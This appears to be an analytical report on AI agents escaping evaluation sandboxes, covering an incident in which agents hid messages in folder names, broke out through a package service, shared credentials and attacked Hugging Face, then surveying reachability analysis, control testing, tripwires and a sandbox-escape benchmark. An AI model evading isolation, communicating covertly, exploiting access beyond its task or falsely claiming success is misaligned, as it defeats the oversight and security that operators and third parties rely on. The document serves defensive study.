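The message board returned that afternoon. OpenAI had closed one way of writing to shared storage, but agents now wrote their messages in the names of folders, which they could create with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The theory of covert channels explains why closing one route tends to leave others open. METR's understanding is that Artifactory was not explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating, so OpenAI had no broken protection to repair.

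Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. By the investigators' count, roughly 1,200 joined the main board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. (Some press accounts speak of thousands of agents on the board, which is too high.)

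The investigators and OpenAI give somewhat different motives for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR reports that within hours of starting the board, the agents could already produce the secret text that counts as a solution, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. If METR's account is right, hiding the answers better would not have kept these agents inside the sandbox.

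The two failures of isolation reinforced each other. The board helped agents find the first route to the internet, and from 26 June they were explicitly sharing the technique on the board. The agent that found the exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July posted them for the others. METR concludes that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Contact between runs therefore threatens the sandbox's isolation from the internet as well as the validity of evaluation scores.

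Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the Hugging Face machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a first command on one machine to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. On 12 July, an agent used the package service to bring a 731-megabyte private file back into OpenAI's environment, so the route carried data in both directions.

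Material in shared storage also outlasted the agents that had put it there. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the service's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. No agent had needed to maintain access in the meantime. The next day, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

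### What agents learned while the route was open

The OpenAI model that drove the attack had been trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were both available. OpenAI later reviewed the model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had increased during one training run and had sometimes earned a reward. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

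OpenAI thinks the habit began when the models learned from a legitimate collaboration tool that working with other agents helps. It says only that reinforcement during training "likely" made the improvised board a more obvious idea later. This inference is reasonable, but trends within a training run can't show how the model would have behaved if the route had been closed.

If the inference is right, a leak in a training environment does damage that outlasts the repair, because the model later run in the repaired sandbox has already practised getting out. This is a reason to check training sandboxes as strictly as those for hacking tests. The first message, the failed escape attempt on 8 May and the first known file all came well before the July evaluations, and the message and the attempt came from training runs.

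### Looking for routes on paper

An operator can use reachability analysis to look for indirect routes without sending any traffic. The method treats the network as a graph in which each machine or service is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first can send data to the second. The operator then checks whether any path of arrows leads from the sandbox to the internet.

Searching even a large graph for a path is easy, but drawing the arrows correctly is much harder, because in a real network they depend on routing tables and firewall rules that may run to many thousands of lines. Three published systems draw the arrows automatically, in different ways.

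Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012) introduced *Header Space Analysis*, a method that works with sets of packet headers. The header at the start of each network packet gives its source, destination and other details, and a header of L bits is one of 2^L possible strings. The method describes each router or firewall as a function, T, that takes a packet's header and arrival port and returns the headers and ports with which the packet leaves, or nothing if the device drops it.

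To find out whether A can reach B, the analyst takes H, the set of all headers A could send, and applies each device's function in turn along every path from A to B. For a path with three devices, the result is T₃(T₂(T₁(H))). If the result is empty for every path, no packet can get from A to B in the model. This calculation covers every packet A could send, whereas a connection test tries only a handful. On Stanford University's backbone network, the method checked reachability between two subnets in 13 seconds.

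*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel et al., 2015) describes Batfish, a tool that uses configuration files to work out how a network would forward traffic, so an operator can check a change before making it. When a rule fails, Batfish can produce an example packet that breaks it. On two large university networks, it found many misconfigurations, most of which the operators confirmed as errors.

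*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes et al., 2019) describes Tiros, Amazon's system for analyzing cloud networks. Tiros translates a customer's virtual network and Amazon's rules for forwarding traffic into formal logic, then uses automated theorem provers to answer questions about reachability. Amazon offers Tiros to customers as part of a security product and uses it internally to check that its own services maintain their security invariants.

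A small example shows what such an analysis can and can't do for a sandbox. Take four nodes:

- S, the sandbox
- P, the package service
- R, the approved package registries
- I, the rest of the internet

The design has two arrows, S → P and P → R. An analyst who starts at S can reach P and then R but not I, so the sandbox passes.

Suppose P's software has an undiscovered request-forgery flaw. The flaw lets an agent in S make P contact any address, which amounts to a third arrow, P → I, and completes the path S → P → I. An analyst who repeats the search every hour will still get a pass, because no setting has changed and the graph contains only the behaviour its author knows of.

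The answer depends, however, on what the analyst uses an arrow to mean. In the example, the arrows out of P show what its software is *supposed* to contact. They could instead show what the network would *allow* P's machine to contact if its software did something unexpected. In that case, if no firewall limits the machine, the graph includes P → I from the start and the search finds the path at once. OpenAI's package service reached a bug tracker that has nothing to do with packages, so the network rules around it were presumably broad enough that this stricter analysis would have found the path before any agent did.

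Under the stricter analysis, every service with broad access to the outside counts as an exit, including many that will never let anything out. For each one, the operator has to accept the risk, remove the service or put a firewall around it. A firewall that lets P contact only R would remove the arrow from P to I, even if P's software has flaws. But the firewall may also have a flaw, and R may also provide a route out, as Claude's harmful package on PyPI showed.

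All three tools also share a limitation. They model how a network forwards packets, but a package service receives one request from the sandbox and later makes another of its own. A packet-level tool will correctly report that nothing from S gets past P, so the operator has to check separately what P can reach and combine the two results.

The message board was easier to foresee than the zero-day because it relied only on known features of the product. One run could write to the package service and another could read from it, so there was a path from the first run to the second through the service. An analyst who counted shared storage as a connection would have found that path before April without running a test.

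Any such graph also has to change with the environment. An engineer on OpenAI's Agent Security team, writing anonymously, describes thousands of researchers building and modifying thousands of environments, and each change can affect the assumptions behind the security design. Software can regenerate the network part of a graph from the current settings after each change, but it can't as easily regenerate the part that records how a third-party application behaves. The July route ran through that part.

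### OpenAI's new architecture

On 20 July, OpenAI required all workloads in the affected environment to run in microVMs and at first denied them all outbound access. It also blocked the package service and later removed it from the environment. OpenAI's technical report describes a longer-term plan based on the assumption that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised, possibly through a previously unknown flaw.

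High-risk workloads now have one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding cluster. If a flaw defeats one set, the other is still in place. The benefit depends on how independent the two sets really are, because two firewalls controlled by the same administrator account can fail together. OpenAI is therefore also adding controls that stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. Agents showed the need for these controls on 19 July, when they created public load balancers.

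High-risk or untrusted code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. This requirement is sensible, but it would not have closed the July route, because the agents' containers already ran inside a virtual machine and the route went through the package service.

A virtual machine may not contain an AI agent for long in any case. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a tester at the security company Trail of Bits found that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of an ordinary virtual machine. The tester blames the amount of software that an attacker can reach from inside, which even a harmless feature such as a display increases.

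OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk workloads can still contact. Removing a service gives stronger protection than restricting it, because a restricted service may still contain unknown flaws. Removal takes the service's node out of the graph along with every arrow through it, including arrows no analyst has drawn, so it protects against a zero-day in that service even if nobody has found it. Operators must then supply packages another way, for example by installing them before the run starts.

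OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from direct and "transitive" internet access (its term for access through an intermediary), but still permits one service, a cached internet service, when a workflow needs it. A cache that only returns stored copies doesn't need to contact anything outside during the run, so it is much less useful as a relay than a service that fetches pages live. OpenAI will allow live fetching for other research case by case. Those exceptions deserve the closest attention because of what agents did with WebCache in May.

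OpenAI also plans to use automated probers and red-teaming agents to test whether the new controls hold. It has not yet published results showing how well the architecture works. Later, in September, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the internet's name-lookup system, to access an outside chatbot. The agent had again got out through the kind of service that operators tend to leave open, though it isn't clear whether the new controls were in place in that environment.

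### Would better isolation be enough?

Many security practitioners saw the incident as an ordinary engineering failure. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek. Ptacek thought that even a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable tools, could escape this way and break into most networks. In this view, the events surprised only people who had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder.

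The blog post *ai safety vs security* makes a similar argument and attributes the problem to habit. People who train models are used to improving a success rate, whereas a security engineer expects the fix for a known weakness to work every time. The post points to another OpenAI environment that agents escaped. Its designers assumed that blocking one type of web request would stop agents from writing to the internet, and they allowlisted a cloud company's entire storage domain. The post argues that any competent reviewer would have rejected that design.

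The post also criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for not promising to run hacking evaluations only without internet access. This is partly unfair, because Anthropic's practices for its partners make a sealed sandbox the default, and OpenAI's new rules forbid even transitive access for high-risk workloads. Both companies do allow exceptions.

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, tries to judge between this camp and the people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make models want what their developers intend. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who does not normally work on AI, accepts the security camp's account of the past. OpenAI had not contained its agents properly, so the incident can't show whether the fault lay with the models or only with the infrastructure. He suspects that no security team had clear authority to overrule the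 researchers who run training and evaluations. If so, a better firewall design would be only part of the remedy.

Green's summary reverses the order of two events. He says the agents found flaws in the package service and then turned it into a message board. In fact, they had created the board two weeks earlier without needing a flaw, which reflects worse on the design and strengthens his later points.

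Green's main objection to relying on sandboxes is that useful agents need information from packages, databases, tools and often live web pages, and most of these involve two-way traffic. He compares a perfect sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls whose front gate stays open all day for visitors and parcels. The walls still help because they force everything through the gate, but security now depends on inspecting what passes. Agents produce far too much traffic for people to read, so another model will have to inspect it, probably a cheaper and less capable one. Operators then have to trust that model, so Green concludes that using a model to guard a sandbox recreates the alignment problem in another form.

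Green offers one piece of evidence about such guards, though he advises treating it with some skepticism. When the METR investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the attack, it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

The argument is strong for training runs that cover every kind of office work, and for products that people use to browse the web. It is weaker for a hacking test, where the target can sit inside the sandbox and operators can install the packages beforehand, so the sandbox can stay sealed most of the time. Green notes that sealing the sandbox makes it more obvious to the agent that it is in a test, and Irregular has argued that it makes the test less realistic, but an evaluator can decide to accept these drawbacks. Also, not every guard has to be a model. In the design of Muse, a personal agent from Meta that Green describes,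 models judge whether an action looks safe, but a component that follows fixed rules makes the decision. Fixed rules can limit where a request goes, but they are much less help in deciding whether a folder name is a message.

The investigators from METR and Redwood are more pessimistic about containment. Cotra told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Companies can harden their sandboxes, but Cotra says agents will be much more capable in six months. If their motives are the same, they will try as hard as they can to find the remaining holes. Cotra wants a new science, and minimum standards enforced on everyone, so that models are no longer inclined to cheat on their tests.

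The two days between the rebuild and the next escape fit that prediction well. But the investigation is not evidence that good isolation would fail. It covered what the agents did and why, not OpenAI's planned repairs. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The investigators can establish how persistent the agents were and how many cooperated once they could. The agents persisted against a service that had one serious flaw after another, so their persistence is weak evidence of how they would have fared with no such service to attack.

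Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a middle position. They believe known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they deny that controlling agents is a matter of applying 30-year-old security techniques. They expect control to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in it, and they would rather see extra money go to control than to alignment. They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, so their optimism now depends on changes in how the companies are run as well as on research.

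Their position seems closest to the evidence. If OpenAI had removed the package service on 5 July instead of rebuilding it, neither the route the agents used from 8 July nor the board on which they organised the attack would have existed. The agents might have found another route, since two of them had taken over virtual machines by 9 July, but nobody has shown that they had one. So better isolation would very probably have prevented this incident. The September case is some evidence that it will not be enough for later models.

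Green's last argument concerns harm that agents can do without a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. One agent had decided that attacking Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", but changed its mind when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Green sees in this both parts of a computer worm, a text that takes over an agent and an agent that will pass the text on to the next one. In an evaluation, operators can stop the text from spreading between runs by giving each run its own storage. They can't do that for a personal assistant, because its users want it to read their email and shared documents.

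## Automated testing of security controls

A sandbox needs barriers that keep an agent in, as well as controls that detect escape attempts and alert a person. Companies that don't work on AI have the same need on their own networks. They buy firewalls and monitoring software and hire people to watch the alerts, but often learn which parts don't work only when an intruder gets past them. To find out sooner, many practise control validation, which means triggering a harmless test event and checking whether the controls block or report it.

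### The basic cycle

A tester picks a known attacker behaviour from a catalogue and runs a harmless imitation of it inside the environment. The tester records whether each control blocked, reported or missed the event. Someone then repairs any gap and reruns the test.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends a similar routine, which ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) summarises. The team selects a technique, identifies the products that should deal with it, tests them, analyses the results and repeats this for every product. It then adjusts its staffing, procedures and technology. CISA wants teams to do this continually on live systems.

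The record needs more detail than pass or fail. Lavezzo (2024) gives a sample table with one row per technique and one column per control, with each result marked missed, logged, blocked or alerted. The entries are made up, but the layout is useful, particularly the "n/a" mark for a control that could not have seen the event, such as a firewall when the event happened entirely inside one machine.

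It may seem simpler to count the successes and failures already in the logs. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) explains why that count flatters the control. The paper represents a control's success rate by a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. It has two parameters, α and β, and new evidence updates it like this:

Beta(α, β) → Beta(α + prevented, β + failed)

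The estimated success rate is the mean of the distribution, α / (α + β). Suppose α and β both start at 1, which treats every rate as equally likely, and the logs show nine blocked attacks and one failure. The estimate is then 10/12, or 83 percent. If ten more attacks got through without leaving a trace, the estimate should have been 10/22, or 45 percent, but nobody could tell that from the logs. A tester who launches an attack knows that it happened, and can therefore count a failure that the logs missed.

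### The catalogue and the tools

The usual catalogue of attackers' methods is ATT&CK, which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. It groups techniques and sub-techniques under tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as stealing credentials. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks, including new techniques that target AI or use it. In April, according to that month's *Updates* (2026), MITRE split the old "Defense Evasion" tactic into "Stealth", which covers hiding from a control, and "Defense Impairment", which covers damaging one. A sandbox tester needs both.

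**Atomic Red Team** is a library of small tests matched to ATT&CK. Each has few dependencies, and a tester can paste it into a terminal or run it through an automation program. According to Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team* (2024), the library's main purpose is to find out whether monitoring produces useful telemetry, the raw record of what happened on a machine, so it tests detection more than prevention. Because each test is small, the gap is easy to locate when one leaves no record, but a single test can't show whether an attacker could get from one step to the next.

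**Caldera**, originally a MITRE project, chains such steps together. *CALDERA* (Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, 2022) describes a central server that sends instructions to small programs planted on the machines under test. The paper calls these programs agents, but no language model is involved. Caldera came with nearly a thousand actions, many of them imported from Atomic Red Team. An action can have preconditions, and the server searches each action's output for facts that later actions can use.

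Caldera's planner chooses what to do next. Earlier versions included planners that reasoned towards a goal, but the developers were adding actions faster than they could write the formal descriptions this reasoning needs. The planners supplied in 2022 either worked through the actions in a fixed order of priority or grouped them into stages that imitate the phases of an attack. An AI agent that rethinks its plan after every failure is much more flexible than these planners. Caldera entered the Apache Software Foundation's incubator in December 2025, so the planners may have changed since.

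Chained tests are also harder to interpret. The network can change between steps, and a step may fail only because an earlier one did, which a careless tester would mistake for a control blocking it. The system in *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025) therefore checks an action's preconditions immediately before running it.

Commercial products that automate these tests are called **breach and attack simulation**. *COHORT* (2026) describes them as replaying curated attack playbooks against live or emulated systems to find gaps in the controls. They can run continuously, so they detect control drift, the gradual weakening of a control as people change its configuration. Penetration testers, people hired to break in, test less often and cover less, but they can try new combinations. *HAVE* (2026) describes the commercial products as broader and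 its own tool as deeper, because its tool measures how exploitable one weakness is on one particular machine. This comparison is self-interested but seems fair.

In **security chaos engineering**, an engineer deliberately introduces a mistake that defenders could make, such as opening a network port that should be closed, and watches which controls and people detect it. Shortridge (2023), in *From Lemons to Peaches*, defines it as continual experimentation to verify that systems work as their owners believe and to make them more resilient to attack. The approach comes from Netflix, where a program called Chaos Monkey shut down the company's servers during business hours so that engineers would build services that survived the shutdowns.

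In the Snyk podcast interview *Security Chaos Engineering*, Aaron Rinehart, who applied chaos engineering to security at UnitedHealth Group, explains how it differs from breach and attack simulation. His experiments introduce one fault, while a simulated attack may take many steps. In a system with hundreds or thousands of interacting services, he says, a long attack generates so much data that it's hard to tell what worked and what broke.

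Rinehart also says he has never seen a chaos experiment succeed the first time, though he was selling tools for this work and may remember selectively. He repeats a story from his co-founder about a bank that was too nervous to experiment in production. The bank took down a server in its staging environment, a separate copy used for testing, and production went down too. Luckily, everyone who could repair it was already in the room. Even second-hand, the story is a good warning to anyone who breaks a control in a supposedly separate environment, and a strong reason not to do so in a sandbox with a capable AI agent inside.

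### Following one forbidden connection

Suppose an operator schedules a harmless connection from inside a sandbox to an outside address that the policy forbids. The firewall should block the connection and log the attempt, the monitoring system should turn the log entry into an alert, and a person should respond. The table lists the main combinations of results.

| Firewall | Log | Alert | What the result reveals |
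|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Entry | Raised | The controls work for this path at this moment |
| Blocks | Entry | None | The boundary holds, but an agent could keep probing it unnoticed |
| Blocks | No entry | None | Investigators would have no record of a real attempt, and the test itself may have malfunctioned |
| Allows | Entry | Raised | Prevention has failed, and safety depends on how fast someone stops the run |
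| Allows | Entry | None | Investigators could find an escape later, if they thought to look |
| Allows | No entry | None | Only the test shows that the path is open |

A simple connectivity check would pass all of the first three rows. The second row deserves more attention than it usually gets. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls refused a connection from the agent, which then got out through the package service. That refusal was probably the best warning available before the attack on Hugging Face, but it apparently didn't lead anyone to investigate, since OpenAI dates its detection of the suspicious activity to 19 July.

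The January intrusion by Anthropic's model, which went unnoticed in the transcripts until August, is closer to the fifth row.

Even an alert that arrives may be of little use, as Rinehart's team learned at UnitedHealth. They expected that if someone opened a port by mistake, the firewalls would immediately detect and block it and the security staff would get an alert. To test this, they deliberately opened ports in the company's Amazon cloud systems. The firewalls caught only about 60 percent of them, because the configurations of the commercial and non-commercial environments had drifted apart. A configuration-management tool that the company was "barely paying" for caught them all.

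The security staff received an alert but couldn't tell which cloud machine it came from, because address translation hid the machine's real address. Rinehart told Snyk that tracing it could have taken between 30 minutes and three hours in a real incident. The team fixed this by adding identifying data to the event. His slides from the time (Rinehart, 2020) give a slightly different account, in which the port change itself produced no alert and the configuration tool notified the security staff.

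The missing address would matter just as much for sandboxes. If hundreds of runs send traffic through one gateway and the alert shows only the gateway's address, responders know that some agent is trying to get out but not which run to stop.

### How often controls block and report attacks

The largest set of figures comes from a vendor. Picus sells breach and attack simulation, and its *Blue Report 2026* covers more than 338 million simulated attacks in its customers' environments between January and June 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, gives the main results:

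| Picus measurement (vendor data) | Share of simulated attacks |
|---|---|
| Prevented, all attacks | 69% |
| Prevented, after the attacker has authenticated access | 37% |
| Logged | 58% |
| Raised an alert | 14% |

The 37 percent is the more relevant prevention figure for a sandbox because the agent starts inside it. The results also vary widely by technique. Customers' controls stopped about 90 percent of attempts to move to another machine by one conspicuous method, but only about 10 percent of attempts to look around and collect data.

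Picus analysed these results itself, and it benefits when companies conclude they need more testing. Its customers are not a random sample of companies, and running 338 million simulations doesn't correct for that. There appears to be no independent replication of the figures, and no comparable published rates for AI evaluation sandboxes. The alert figure is also hard to interpret, because a company may reasonably not want an alert for every attack it blocks. A sealed sandbox has fewer innocent connection attempts, so its operators can be stricter about alerts.

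Independent measurements exist for narrower questions. *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021) used four kinds of malicious file to test products that protect individual computers. More than half of the 112 attacks succeeded, and most of the successful ones raised no alert. The products may have improved in the five years since, so the study is better evidence that silent failures are common than of their current rate.

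MITRE also tests security products every year by imitating a known attacker group. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) explains that MITRE measures telemetry coverage separately from analytic coverage, which counts only the steps that a product identified as malicious. A product can record most of an attack without identifying it as malicious, leaving a person to recognize it. The Picus figures for logs and alerts show a similar gap.

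An alert can also be misleading. *Laccolith* (2023) tested Atomic Red Team and a similar tool against several antivirus products. Installing the tools set off alerts, so the antivirus had to be turned off for that stage. When the tools ran their actions, the intrusive ones raised alerts, but quiet ones such as taking a screenshot got past every product. A tester who sees an alert therefore has to check whether the product recognised the behaviour or just the testing tool, since an AI agent typing its own commands doesn't bring that tool with it.

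None of these figures covers what people do with an alert. In August 2026, CISA published the results of two simultaneous simulated attacks on American organisations, which provide an unusually good comparison. It used nearly identical methods on both and eventually took full control of both networks, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

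When CISA's team tested a government organisation, the monitoring software raised alerts, but thousands of false ones, many ranked as more severe, buried them. The team read the security staff's email and found that nobody had noticed. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the organisation would probably have passed an audit, since it had the software, the logs and a review process. At a water utility, staff isolated the first three compromised computers in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, so CISA had to abandon the covert phase and start again with access that insiders gave it. Two organisations are too few to establish a rate, but the comparison shows that a test which ends when the alert fires can miss the most important failure, which is that nobody notices the alert.

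### Probers and tripwires at OpenAI

After the July incident, OpenAI announced plans to add new monitoring signals, "deception-based tripwires, and automated probers" to its research environment, to detect more and to test regularly whether controls work. A prober is a program that repeatedly attempts something the controls should stop or report, much like the scheduled connection above. OpenAI doesn't specify what its probers will attempt or how it will score them. It also describes separate work on using its own models to look for unknown weaknesses, which is harder than repeating a fixed test.

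A tripwire is a planted file, credential or service that has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. Unlike ordinary detection rules, it can detect an intruder without recognising the method of attack. It should also produce few false alarms, which would have helped the government organisation in CISA's test.

OpenAI's agents collected and shared credentials, so a planted credential in the right place might well have exposed them early. But in a hacking test, looking for credentials may be the assigned task. The evaluator has to put the planted credential clearly outside the permitted scope, or it will trigger an alert when the agent is doing what it was told. An agent that suspects a trap can also leave the credential alone, so the absence of an alert doesn't prove that no agent has been there.

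A tripwire can itself fail, for example if its alert goes to an abandoned mailbox or someone deletes the planted file during a clean-up. A prober can touch the tripwire on a schedule and confirm that the alert reaches the people on duty. Decoys can also distort an automated test. Alford and colleagues warn that Caldera's simple planners will try fake credentials one after another until none are left. A human attacker would be more selective, and a capable AI agent probably would be too. A tripwire that catches Caldera every time may therefore do much worse against such an agent.

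On-call staff need testing as well. On 27 June, an alert for a port sweep, a systematic search for open network services, led OpenAI to the message board. The monitoring had worked and the responders understood much of what was happening, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

When OpenAI's new monitoring of agents' reasoning raises a serious alert, the company now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company. A drill that begins with a test alert and ends with a stopped run would show whether the rule and the tools work. OpenAI has not said that its probers will run such drills.

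### Known techniques and new ones

The main objection to this approach is that a catalogue contains only techniques someone has already described, and capable agents find new ones. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* acknowledges that simulation libraries don't test unknown vulnerabilities or novel ways of avoiding detection, so it treats a product's score as an upper bound on how well the controls perform. A sandbox that blocks 95 percent of a catalogue may block far less of what an inventive agent tries.

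Defenders who prepare for a list of techniques can also struggle against slight variations on them. After an earlier simulated attack on a US federal agency, CISA (2024) concluded that detection based on "known-bad" behaviour had made alternative techniques harder to notice.

The repair step has the same weakness. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a program that writes a starter detection rule for each attack that a simulation found unguarded. The rules for attacks on language models were tested on two public collections of harmful prompts that had not been used to write them. They fired on 30 percent of the sample from one collection and 14 percent of the sample from the other, and also on 7.7 percent of harmless inputs. These starter rules were made from templates, and an expert could improve them. Still, a repaired control that passes its old test may detect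 little else, so a tester should vary the event when retesting.

OpenAI's incident strongly supports the objection. Its agents found several flaws in the package service that no catalogue would have contained, because they were unknown at the time. One of them let the agents replace a trusted container image in the service's cache with their own.

But several of the 2026 failures didn't require a previously unknown vulnerability. The machines in Irregular's environment were connected to the internet. On 19 July, some of OpenAI's agents took over a host through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, using an existing exploit that they downloaded and adapted. The simulated attacks that CISA published in August also needed no unknown vulnerability. They defeated two real organisations through default settings and exposed passwords.

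The catalogue is also more useful against new exploits than the objection suggests, because an agent still has to do something after using one. The flaw that made OpenAI's agents administrators of the package service was new, but the port sweep that raised the alert the next day is very familiar attacker behaviour. The alert on 19 July was for unusual activity by accounts linked to the same service. Defenders can rehearse their response to behaviour like this without knowing which flaw made it possible, but they can't rely on it to reveal the agents every time. In July, OpenAI's agents had been getting online for 11 days before an alert exposed them.

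OpenAI's message board required no new exploit, but a standard attack library might still have missed it because the agents had permission to write the files. A tester would have needed to start from the isolation property, that runs have no contact with each other, and try to break it. Tests for an evaluation sandbox should therefore come from its own isolation properties as well as from ATT&CK. Tests of known techniques take little enough effort to repeat often, and failing one is a clear reason to stop and repair the sandbox. Even if the sandbox passes them all, an agent could still find a way out that nobody has listed, so testing for that requires a tester who can improvise.

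## Using AI models to test the boundary

An AI agent testing a sandbox can improvise, and it can be the same model that the sandbox will later have to contain. Agents have also attacked the machines around a test without anyone asking them to. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1 model, during a hacking exercise, found a misconfigured management interface on the machine hosting the evaluation and used it to read protected files. Evaluators who ask an agent to attempt such an attack under supervision can find the opening before a real evaluation depends on the sandbox.

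Testing a sandbox with an AI agent is risky because the agent is told to escape, which the sandbox exists to prevent. If the agent succeeds, it can act on whatever is outside.

### A sandbox inside a second sandbox

SandboxEscapeBench, the benchmark that Marchand and colleagues built at AISI and the University of Oxford, deals with this by putting one sandbox inside another. The evaluation program, Inspect, starts a virtual machine and stores a small text file, the flag, on it. Inspect then starts a container inside the virtual machine and sends the model's commands into the container. The model has to escape the container to read the flag, so reading it proves the escape. Even then, the model is still inside the virtual machine and cut off from the computer that runs Inspect.

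Inspect compares the submitted text with the flag and ignores what the model claims. This precaution proved necessary because DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87 percent of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt.

The nesting is only as secure as its outer layer, the virtual machine, and the benchmark doesn't test escapes from that layer. Schneier reported a Trail of Bits result in which a model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine, which suggests that the outer layer may no longer contain the strongest models.

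During development, models also reached the flag in four ways that the designers had not intended. In two of these, the model ignored the weakness planted in the container and logged in to the virtual machine with default credentials. The team closed all four openings. Such shortcuts spoil a benchmark's measurements, but they would be the most useful result for the owner of a real sandbox because they reveal openings nobody knew about. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* similarly concludes that gaps appear in container set-ups even when security-conscious teams design them.

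The agents also had a working internet connection, though no search tool, and one of the shortcuts relied on a file the model downloaded from GitHub. Nesting protects the evaluator's computer, but it doesn't protect third parties if the agent is online. Anthropic's later rules for escape tests forbid internet access, which seems right given the events of the summer.

### Eighteen planted weaknesses

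Each of the 18 SandboxEscapeBench tasks gives the model a container with one deliberate weakness in the orchestration software, the runtime or the kernel. All the weaknesses belong to publicly documented classes, and the team had a working solution for each, so no task required a zero-day. The model gets a shell, usually with administrator rights inside the container. It is told to escape but not which weakness is present. Nobody monitors for intrusions, so it doesn't need to avoid detection.

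One security expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others rated them independently, with substantial agreement. A specialist would need less than ten minutes for a level-1 task, which involves an obvious misconfiguration, and one or two hours for a level-5 task.

Every model attempted each task five times. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the budget for each attempt, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

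| Model | Level 1 (3 tasks) | Level 2 (3) | Level 3 (7) | Level 4 (2) | Level 5 (3) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First round, 2.5 million tokens** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 nano | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93 | 53 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
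| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| **Newer models, 100 million tokens** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

According to the paper's summary, no model in the first round succeeded at level 4 or 5, but its detailed results show that Opus 4.5 succeeded in two of 14 attempts at level 5. Both successes were on a task where Opus 4.5 had found an unintended shortcut during development, which may explain the discrepancy.

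The results on the left side of the table matter most for anyone running a sandbox today. The best models of 2025 escaped every time from containers with misconfigurations common in developer tools and hastily built test programs. Many first-round attempts cost around a dollar, so an attacker or an unmonitored agent could afford many. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the minimum should be a virtual machine with a locked-down container inside it.

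Difficulty ratings made for human experts are a poor guide to which of the harder tasks a model can solve. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded in almost half of their attempts at level 5 and none at level 4. This may be chance, since there were only two level-4 tasks, but a tester shouldn't assume that a boundary is safe from a model just because a person would find it hard to cross.

The claim that Mythos Preview has "saturated" the benchmark also needs some care. The paper contrasts a 56 percent success rate for Opus 4.5 with 100 percent for Mythos Preview, but the 100 percent is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in five attempts. The share of successful attempts rose from 52 to 84 percent, with forty times the token budget.

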